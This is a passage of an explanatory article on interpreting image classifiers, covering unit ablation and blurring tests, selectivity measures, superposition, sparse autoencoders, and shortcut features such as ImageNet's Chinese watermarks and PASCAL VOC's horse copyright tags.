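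Conversely, a feature may matter even if removing one of its detectors does no damage. The network may have two snow units and need only one, just as either the lamp or the side table is enough to identify a bedroom. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study in which removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but removing several together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

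*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) addresses this by removing many groups of filters and giving each filter a score, so that the scores predict the effect of removing untested groups. Suppose removing both snow units causes a 10-point drop, but removing either alone causes none. If all four combinations of keeping and removing the two units are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores give each unit 5 points. These scores correctly show that both units are involved, but not that either one is enough to prevent the drop.

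Blurring part of a picture can change a classifier's answer even when removing the corresponding feature from the network does not. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and used a sparse autoencoder to find features in its last convolutional stage. The eight features tested included ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and blurred the area around them. This changed the classifier's answer in 22.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent when random areas of the same pictures were blurred. Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image never changed the answer.

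| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the area around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0 |
| Blurring a random area | 1.074 | 4.5 |
| Setting the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0 |
| Setting a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0 |

Sharma attributes this result to the classifier spreading its evidence over several features and places. However, the blurred area covered up to nine of the map's 49 positions, nearly a fifth of the picture, so blurring also removed much that was unrelated to the chosen feature. The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one network, and removing groups of related features would be a fairer comparison.

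In a vision transformer, attention mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be active in one place because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the patches that caused them and found that these were often not the patches where the feature was most active. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so it is better described as a detector for roaring faces. Blurring only the mouth would test just part of what activates it.

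## Whether a concept sits in one unit or in a combination of units

Removing a unit can show that a network's decisions depend on it, but calling the unit a bed detector also assumes that it responds reliably to beds. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity and concluded that convolutional image classifiers learn no object detectors in their hidden layers.

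### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

The researchers ran AlexNet on the ImageNet training photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies if judged only by the 60 images that activate it most, 59 of which show a Monarch. Those 59 are less than 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. The others are spread over the unit's whole range. Their average activation is 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

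Gale and colleagues calculated several measures of selectivity, which give very different impressions of this unit:

| Measure | What it measures | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | Share of the 60 strongest responses that come from one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | Average response to the class compared with the average response to everything else | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does | Below 0.05 |
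| Maximum informedness | Recall plus specificity minus 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

Specificity is the share of images from other classes whose activation stays below the threshold. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that fires equally often on butterflies and on everything else.

Class-conditional mean selectivity is the measure that Morcos and colleagues used in their removal experiments:

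$$S=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average activation for the class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ the average for all other images. A score of 0.92 means that the average Monarch activates the unit 24 times as strongly as the average image of something else. That sounds decisive, but more than four fifths of all the images don't activate this unit at all, which makes the second average very low.

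The measure can also overstate or understate how selective a unit is. A unit that responds only to a single photograph of a butterfly scores a perfect 1. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for everything else scores only 0.06, even if every image in the class activates it more than any other image does. In AlexNet, one fc7 unit scored 0.94 for a class that supplied only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most. Another scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw".

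Across the units tested, top-60 precision and mean selectivity correlated at only 0.38, and informedness correlated with each of them at about 0.15. Whether selective units matter more than others may therefore depend on how a researcher measures selectivity.

### How rarity affects the error rate

Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above the best threshold were not Monarchs, both for unit 1199 and for the unit with the highest informedness, which also prefers Monarchs. This "false alarm rate" was at least 96 per cent for every unit they tested.

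The paper's methods section defines the false alarm rate as the share of non-butterflies that set off the unit. The results give something else, the share of the unit's firings that are wrong. As with the aeroplane unit in the previous section, this depends heavily on how rare the category is:

$$\text{share wrong}=\frac{f\,N_{\text{other}}}{f\,N_{\text{other}}+r\,N_A}$$

Here $r$ is recall, $f$ is 1 minus specificity, and the two $N$s are the numbers of images outside and inside the class. Suppose a unit has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96. It fires on 1,179 of the 1,241 Monarchs and on 28,812 (4 per cent) of the 720,295 other images, so about 96 per cent of its firings are wrong. If half the test images were Monarchs, 96 per cent of its firings would be right.

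The formula also shows that the reported rates are slightly too high. The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91. Even with perfect recall, that unit could fire on at most 9 per cent of the other images, so at most 98.1 per cent of its firings could be wrong. Unit 1199 has an informedness of 0.82, and its recall can't exceed 0.94 because 72 Monarchs don't activate it, so at most 98.7 per cent of its firings could be wrong. The minimum of 96 per cent, however, is what one would expect from a fairly good detector of something this rare.

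Even after the correction, these units aren't reliable butterfly detectors. The classifier has to pick one class out of a thousand, so the rarity of each class is part of its task. Other butterflies can't account for most of the errors, because ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have at most 1,300 training images each, and the best unit must have fired wrongly on roughly 27,000 images or more.

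Even so, a unit with a 96 per cent error rate can be very useful. In the example above, a random image has a 0.17 per cent chance of showing a Monarch, and one that activates the unit has a 3.9 per cent chance, about 23 times as high. Suppose the network has three such units, and their errors are independent. All three would fire on 1,064 Monarchs and 46 other images, so Monarchs would make up 96 per cent of the images that activate all three. Real units probably share many errors, so combining them would help less, but a later layer can still get a reliable answer by combining several of them.

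Gale and colleagues write that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which is nearly what Yosinski and colleagues meant by useful partial information. They also say that the choice of a standard for "detector" is a matter of terminology. Under one standard they consider, a detector should fire on most members of its category, and most of the images it fires on should belong to that category. For Monarchs in this collection, that requires a specificity above 99.8 per cent.

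### Text and wheels are not output classes

The AlexNet test has a more serious limitation for the claim about text, faces and wheels, because it compares each unit only with ImageNet's classes. Suppose a unit detects wheels perfectly, and wheels appear in every picture of 40 equally common classes and in no others. The test would score the unit against a single class, such as "sports car". The unit would fire for every sports car, but 39 of every 40 firings (97.5 per cent) would count as wrong, so it would score poorly despite detecting wheels perfectly.

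Zhou and colleagues asked people to name whatever the cut-out regions had in common, so they could identify lamp detectors without a "lamp" class. Gale and colleagues used the class labels of whole photographs instead. They came closer to the original claim when they combined three ImageNet classes of bus to test units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Of the 100,000 photographs they used, 300 were labelled as buses.

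In a VGG-16 trained to name scenes, 53 of one unit's top 100 images were buses, about 177 times as many as expected by chance, though the unit also responded at least slightly to 49 per cent of the other pictures. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest dissection score for "bus" had no buses in its top 100. This is good evidence against trusting a dissection label alone. Some errors may come from the photographs' labels, since a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else counts as a mistake.

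Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge images synthesised for AlexNet's units. Each panel contained 100 images made for one unit, and at least five people judged whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80 per cent of a panel's judges said they did for only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units and 3.1 per cent of fc6 units.

The figure for the output units was 59.3 per cent, although each of those units stands for a named class. So the test misses many units whose meaning is known. Participants also had to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and the images came from a separate generator, with the problems described earlier. The result is hard to compare with those of Zhou and colleagues, who showed people real photographs and accepted simpler themes. But it shows that few hidden units produce images that people consistently recognise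 as objects.

### Storing three features in two units

All these measures test whether a single unit detects a concept. A network could instead represent the concept as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. It could then detect wheels accurately even if no single unit did.

A layer might even hold more features than it has units, which is the superposition hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with three features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units, and three features add the following amounts to their activations:

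- text: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- lamps: (−0.5, −0.87)

If each feature's two numbers are drawn as an arrow, the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Activations can be negative in transformers, and in convolutional networks before the step that sets negative values to zero. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero.

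| In the picture | Activations | Text reading | Wheel reading | Lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Text, wheels and lamps | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, the readings are half as strong as they should be, and when all three are present, they are the same as for a picture with none. But if each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of pictures, two or more appear together in only 0.7 per cent, so the network can represent a third feature and rarely make mistakes.

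Rotating all three arrows by 45 degrees leaves the readings unchanged if the next layer's weights rotate too. But both units now respond strongly to text, and one also responds weakly to lamps while the other responds weakly to wheels. Someone examining the units one at a time would find two polysemantic units and no clear detector of wheels or lamps, although the next layer can still read both.

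Superposition could therefore explain polysemantic units such as the one that responds to dog faces and flowers, but such units can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two units store only two features, at right angles to each other, a 45-degree rotation makes both units respond to both features. They add that polysemantic units also arise in models with capacity to spare, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes units in a vision-language model that respond to several distinct visual features, but its claim that this is strong evidence of superposition goes too far.

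Whether overlapping directions cause errors also depends on which features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two features as

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. If two features never appear in the same picture, their interference is zero however much they overlap.

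A similar idea may explain why some networks develop highly selective units. Gale and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Some units in these networks responded more to every word containing a certain letter than to any other word. These units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Words held in memory together could blend and become impossible to tell apart, whereas an image classifier has to name only one picture at a time. However, the recurrent networks were also much smaller than image classifiers, which may be the real reason for the difference.

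Superposition also limits what linear probes can show. Suppose a single unit stores text as +1 and wheels as −1, and each occurs independently in 5 per cent of pictures. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout can account for at most half of the variation in either feature. A readout that can also set negative values to zero accounts for about 95 per cent. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that the layer lacks the information.

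### Recovering the features with a sparse autoencoder

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from the layer's activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

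Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, and in the basic design it also penalises the total strength of the features. The penalty matters because many combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the two-unit example, the three arrows add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could mean text at strength 1, or text at strength 2 with wheels and lamps at strength 1 each. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so the penalty favours the first, simpler explanation.

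Another approach is to split a polysemantic unit according to what activates it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises two such methods. Hesse and colleagues' method replaces a mixed unit in a convolutional network with several units that each respond to one concept, using differences in the earlier activity that feeds it. PURE separates the circuits that lead to the unit. If dog faces and flowers reach a unit through different earlier units, these methods could separate them without a large new set of features.

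In the aircraft study discussed in the previous section, Sharma trained an autoencoder on activations from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network that classified 92.2 per cent of test images correctly. The network's last convolutional stage has 768 units at each position. Sharma treated each position as a separate vector, and the autoencoder rewrote its 768 numbers as 8,192 features. Reconstructions from these features captured 99.8 per cent of the variation in the activations of the test images.

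Sharma picked the eight features for the blurring and removal tests from the 100 with the strongest top responses. None of the eight matched one concept perfectly. The feature for flap track fairings, the streamlined housings under an aircraft's wings, also responded to parts of the fuselage. A feature for rear landing gear sometimes responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s. From this evidence alone, it might represent landing gear, 737s or the landing gear of 737s. Two other features also had top patches from only one family of aircraft.

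Blurring the areas that activated these features affected the classifier's answers more than blurring random areas did, but the effect varied a lot between features. Blurring changed the answer in 54 per cent of cases for the flap track fairings but only 4 per cent for the 737 landing gear.

Blurring only the patch reduced the feature's activation by 0.31 on average, compared with 1.58 when the blur included the neighbouring patches. The smaller blur changed just 1.5 per cent of answers. Receptive fields in such a late layer are much larger than one patch, so a small blur leaves much of the feature's input intact.

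Removing even the most influential single feature, which responds to the wings and engine areas of Boeing 747s, had little effect. Setting it to zero everywhere lowered the correct class's score by 0.24, whereas blurring its surroundings lowered the score by 4.63.

Very little computation follows this layer, so later layers are very unlikely to have made up for the loss. This supports Sharma's view that the evidence is spread over several features. The classifier may recognise an aircraft from its wings, windows or landing gear, or the autoencoder may have split one of the network's features into several pieces. Even removing related features together would not show which explanation is right.

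### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations made from known features. They spread 3,200 features over 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

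If image classifiers behave similarly, an autoencoder will find common features more easily than rare ones, so a feature missing from its list is only weak evidence that the network lacks it. The aircraft autoencoder reconstructed its data far better than these did, but the true features of that data are unknown, so we can't tell how many it recovered.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near fixed random values throughout training.

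| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that high scores on these tests don't establish that an autoencoder has discovered a network's own features. They don't prove that the trained features are meaningless, and they may not carry over to images. Still, a partly random set of directions could in principle produce a feature with a clear theme and some effect on the answer, like several in the aircraft study. Sharma's comparisons with random image areas and random features don't rule this out, because they never compare the trained autoencoder with a partly random one. In any case, most features are inactive at any given moment, so setting a random one to zero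 will usually change nothing.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and interpretability in vision models. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image encoders and three collections of photographs. A captioning program described small squares of the images that most activated a feature. A language model guessed the feature's theme from these descriptions and used it to predict the feature's activity in other images.

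Every autoencoder captured at least 89 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability did not correlate strongly with this score. A low score may partly reflect vague captions rather than a feature that mixes concepts. The scores agreed moderately well with people's judgements, but the researchers tested this on only two features and 14 images.

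### What the top images leave out

A feature can be real and useful but wrongly named. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of naming features in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The usual way is to show the language model the images that activate the feature most. The paper's alternative is to give the image encoder a blank white picture, add the feature's direction to its activations, and ask the language model what it sees.

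The two methods disagreed about one feature. The usual method, which relies on a feature's top images, described it as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while adding the feature to a blank picture produced a description of tangled branches with small dark berries. The researchers looked at the 300 features on which the methods differed most by one measure. In one of the models, the usual method had named an animal for 125 features that responded to the background, even though highlights on the images showed where each feature was active. Hiding everything outside the active regions reduced the number to 19, and the blank-picture method made no such mistakes.

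Those 300 features are not typical, and the blank-picture method did worse than top images on most other measures. But it did much better than adding random directions, so the descriptions depended on the feature and not just on the text the language model tends to produce. Combining both methods gave the best results.

Two features can be active in nearly the same places on the same images and still represent different properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give an example in which one feature represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is. To tell such features apart, they raise or lower one inside an image encoder and use a separate decoder to turn the altered activity back into a picture.

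They tested whether these altered pictures help a language model choose which of two photographs activates a feature more. For DINOv3 features on photographs of birds, the model chose correctly 62.8 per cent of the time when given a written description, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With images of high and low activations, it chose correctly 73.0 per cent of the time, and adding the altered pictures raised this slightly to 74.8. On ImageNet, the altered pictures made the result for DINOv3 slightly worse. The weak result for written descriptions suggests that a short name leaves out much of what these features respond to.

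### Matching groups of features to human concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether human concepts correspond to single features or to groups of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the autoencoders' features with attributes people marked in bird photographs, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, and with objects marked in everyday scenes.

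Their measure of agreement, the F1 score, combines precision and recall. A made-up example shows why a group can score better than any of its members. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. Feature A fires on 45 of them and on 5 other birds, and feature B fires on a different 40 and on 5 more birds without stripes. The F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{wrong firings}+\text{misses}}$$

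which gives 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. If the concept counts as present whenever either feature fires, the score is 0.87.

Klotz and colleagues built groups of up to three features, each time adding the feature that best covered the cases still missing. The groups matched the human concepts better than single features did, for every type of autoencoder they tested. This suggests that a concept missing from every individual feature may still be present in a small group. A search through thousands of features will find some matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

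They also tested whether the matched features follow the concept itself or something that usually accompanies it. An image editor changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, or removed one object from a scene. In the bird example, the features for spots should switch on and those for a plain breast should switch off. The score adds the rates at which these two changes happen, so rates of 40 and 30 per cent would give 0.7. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, so the test separates trained features from these simple controls. The researchers did not try the partly random autoencoders that did so well in the language-model tests, which would be a harder comparison.

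With one type of autoencoder, larger sets of features matched the bird attributes more closely, but their response to the edited pictures fell sharply. Some of the additional matches probably depended on things that tend to occur with an attribute rather than on the attribute itself.

Linear probes trained on the encoders' original outputs, using the human labels, matched the bird attributes much better than any of the autoencoders' features or groups did. The encoders' outputs therefore contain more information about these attributes than the autoencoders isolate, and a weighted combination of many units, learned from the labels, can recover it.

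## Watermark detectors in ImageNet networks

A feature can match a concept merely because it responds to something that usually appears with that concept. In a well-documented case from ImageNet, many training photographs of cartons have Chinese characters printed across the middle, and networks trained on them treat such characters as a sign of a carton. Here a text detector clearly contributes to the network's decisions, many of which are wrong.

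Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that these watermarks give the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. The researchers suspect that the pattern was already present in the web images used to build ImageNet. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the category. It is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its master.

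An invented example shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose 300 photographs of cartons and 100 other pictures carry a Chinese watermark. A network that knows nothing else about a picture should give "carton" a probability of 0.1 per cent without a watermark to go on, and 75 per cent when it detects one. The cross-entropy loss then falls from 6.9 to 0.3 on each of the 300 cartons and rises by about 1.4 on each of the 100 other pictures. The watermark detector therefore greatly lowers the total loss, just as a detector for cardboard flaps would.

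The benefit of detecting the watermark disappears on new pictures. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognises only 48 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of validation images overall.

### Adding a watermark to every image

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white, across the centre of every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across the models in their main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7.

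Some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with cartons, because the characters also cover part of the object. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. If the network had confidently renamed all the lost images "carton", the rise would have been about 27 points. Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50, which helps to separate the two effects:

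| Text across the image | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −27 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −3 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −6 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −8 | +4 |

The Arabic word lowered overall accuracy more than the Chinese numbers did, but it hardly helped with cartons, where a 4-point gain is only two of the 50 validation images. The gain on cartons is therefore a better measure of the shortcut than the overall drop. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its wording, and that the effect is strongest for complex characters like those in the training images. The large Korean effect suggests that the network responds to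 dense, blocky strokes rather than to Chinese specifically.

### Which classes respond to which script

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, asked whether the watermark affects other classes. They took 1,000 sample images from ImageNet, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and printed a random string of seven characters at a random position on copies of the other 998. They made four sets of these copies, one each with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and one with digits. The characters in the first three sets came from the 20 most common in each script. The researchers then ran the plain and watermarked images through 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to two vision transformers.

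For each class output, they measured how well its score separates watermarked images from plain ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plain one:

$$A=P\big(a(\text{watermarked})>a(\text{plain})\big)$$

Suppose an output gives three watermarked images scores of 5, 4 and 2, and three plain images scores of 3, 1 and 0. Pairing each watermarked image with each plain one gives nine pairs, and the watermarked image scores higher in eight of them, so $A$ is 8/9, or about 0.89. For an output that doesn't respond to watermarks, $A$ would be about 0.5.

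Now suppose another output gives the same scores the other way round, with 5, 4 and 2 for the plain images. Its AUC is 1/9, or 0.11, although it separates the two sets equally well. It simply falls when a watermark is present. To count both kinds, Bykov and colleagues defined differentiability as

$$d=\max(A,\,1-A)$$

which is 0.89 for both outputs.

The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi letters and digits naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Text is a fair cue for these classes, which may be partly why the original text detectors formed. Chinese characters produced much higher AUC scores, and the classes that responded most to them had no inherent connection with writing. Besides "carton", these included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Unlike the other scripts, Chinese characters also strongly lowered the scores of some classes.

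Nearly all the networks had outputs that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of its 1,000 classes. All the outputs are weighted sums of the same features, so a few watermark-sensitive features can shift many of them at once, and the 285 classes need not all have had watermarked training pictures. Differentiability also counts classes whose scores fall. Training alone would produce some of these, because a cue that favours "carton" is evidence against classes whose pictures lack it.

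An output can be sensitive to watermarks without changing the network's answer. The score for "broom" could rise a lot on every watermarked picture of a dog and still stay far below the score for the right breed. The AUC measures how reliably a score responds to watermarks, while the accuracy tests by Li and colleagues measure how often an added watermark leads to a wrong answer.

Text is a fair cue for "book jacket" because it will still be common on book jackets in new photographs, but a fair cue can also produce errors. A random string of letters across a photograph of a dog doesn't make it a book jacket, so a higher "book jacket" score is wrong there.

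### Removing the sensitive features

Bykov and colleagues applied the same measure to the layer just before the outputs. Several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, had units there with a differentiability above 0.95. If a unit's activations on plain and watermarked images follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.95 means the watermark shifts the unit's average activation by about 2.3 standard deviations.

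Engineers often reuse this layer for new tasks by keeping the pretrained network fixed and training only a new output layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Before training the new outputs, they ranked the layer's roughly 2,200 units by sensitivity to Chinese characters and left out the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5 per cent, or about 11 units, greatly reduced the new outputs' dependence on the watermark. They could leave out up to 10 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy.

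Bykov and colleagues chose these units only by what they respond to, so the result shows that a small set of watermark-sensitive units accounted for much of the dependence on watermarks. But they retrained the output layer each time, so the experiment doesn't show what silencing those units in the original network would do. They also tested only the outputs and the layer before them, so the study can't show where in the network the watermark detector first appears.

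In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) studied the tenth of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 units. Their method divides the layer's activity into four subspaces of 128 directions each, chosen so that each subspace contributes distinctly to the class score. Heatmaps showed that one subspace responded to the watermark on carton pictures. That subspace's contribution to the "carton" score separated pictures in which the network relied on the watermark from the others with an AUC of 0.909.

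They then tested the network on cartons and the four classes it most often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. When they added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures without cartons, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8, but the researchers had to make those pictures first.

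The network therefore has usable information about the watermark well before its final layers. Each subspace combines 128 directions, so this doesn't mean that VGG-16 has a single watermark unit. In other networks, a single direction can be enough to detect a watermark. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) examined a network in which a different watermark pushes the prediction towards "rook". One of six learned detectors located the watermark with an intersection over union of 0.85. The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues found reached 0.09, but a watermark is a much easier target because it varies less than an aeroplane.

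### Horses with a copyright tag

A model will not necessarily depend on a useful cue in its training data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag near the bottom. Researchers used the collection as a standard test for years before anyone noticed the tags.

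One model was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that measures small image patches in a fixed way, summarises the measurements and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on PASCAL VOC. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 80.45 for the Fisher-vector model and 81.60 for the deep network. Averaged over all 20 categories, the deep network scored about 12 points higher.

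To see what the models relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each value among the inputs that contributed to it. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

In the example with a tag, the Fisher-vector model's largest shares fell on the tag, while the deep network's fell on the horse and its rider. Removing the tag confirmed this, because the Fisher-vector model then no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's decision barely changed. When the researchers added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

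Lapuschkin and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector model summarises eight areas of the image separately, so its classifier can give a large weight to whatever appears in one corner. It also learned only from PASCAL VOC, which is small, whereas the deep network had already learned from ImageNet, whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. The deep network therefore had features for the animals before training on any of the tagged pictures.

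The deep network used a different shortcut. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels along the edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when a program grouped similar heatmaps.

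Deep networks can learn the horse tag too. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to give high scores to PASCAL VOC's horse pictures and low scores to pictures from ImageNet. In some heatmaps, the highest scores fell on the tag, and in others on fences and the bars of jumps. Anything that distinguishes the two collections helps with this task, whether or not it belongs to a horse. They did not test the network with the tag removed, but the heatmaps suggest that pretraining and the task did more than depth to protect Lapuschkin and colleagues' network from relying on the tag.

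### Why training cannot separate good cues from bad ones

Yosinski and colleagues' explanation covers all these cases, because watermarks, copyright tags and blue padding each helped partially predict the training labels. But it explains the carton detector just as well as a detector for wheels, so we can't use it to determine whether a detector responds to something that belongs to the object.

More training data of the same kind would not solve this. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that two causal arrangements can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label. The characters might be part of the product and appear on every carton, or they might come from a few sellers' websites. If the photographs and labels are identical in both cases, no training method can determine which is true without further information.

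Editing the pictures to fix one shortcut may increase the network's dependence on another. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95 per cent of the training images. A second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95 per cent. A normally trained ResNet-50 was 97.6 per cent accurate on test images with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background didn't match the car, 11.2 when only the object didn't, and 69.2 when neither did.

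They then tried a training method that concentrates on the groups of images with the highest loss, using information only about which backgrounds were unusual. Unusual backgrounds lowered a normally trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points, and the new method reduced that drop to 4.2 points. But the drop in accuracy from unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

Alavi explains this with a simplified linear model in which each cue adds to the correct answer's score if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it if it doesn't. Suppose the car's shape counts for 2, the background for 1.5 and the second object for 2.5. These numbers are invented, but the sums follow Alavi's rule:

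| Image | Using all cues | Ignoring the background |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, unusual object | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Unusual background and object | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

A positive total gives the right answer. In the first image, the background had helped the car's shape outweigh the misleading object, so the answer becomes wrong without it. The answer for the second image is still wrong, but by less. Alavi proved that in this model, making the network ignore more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars result is consistent with this, since the accuracy loss on images with both cues unusual fell from 68.5 to 56.5 points. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks, using images with artificially added shortcuts.

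The carton watermark showed the same problem. Some researchers train networks on pictures repainted in random styles so that the networks rely less on texture. Adding a watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points without this training and by 52 points with it. Repainting changes a carton's texture but leaves the shapes of the characters intact, and sometimes makes them stand out more.

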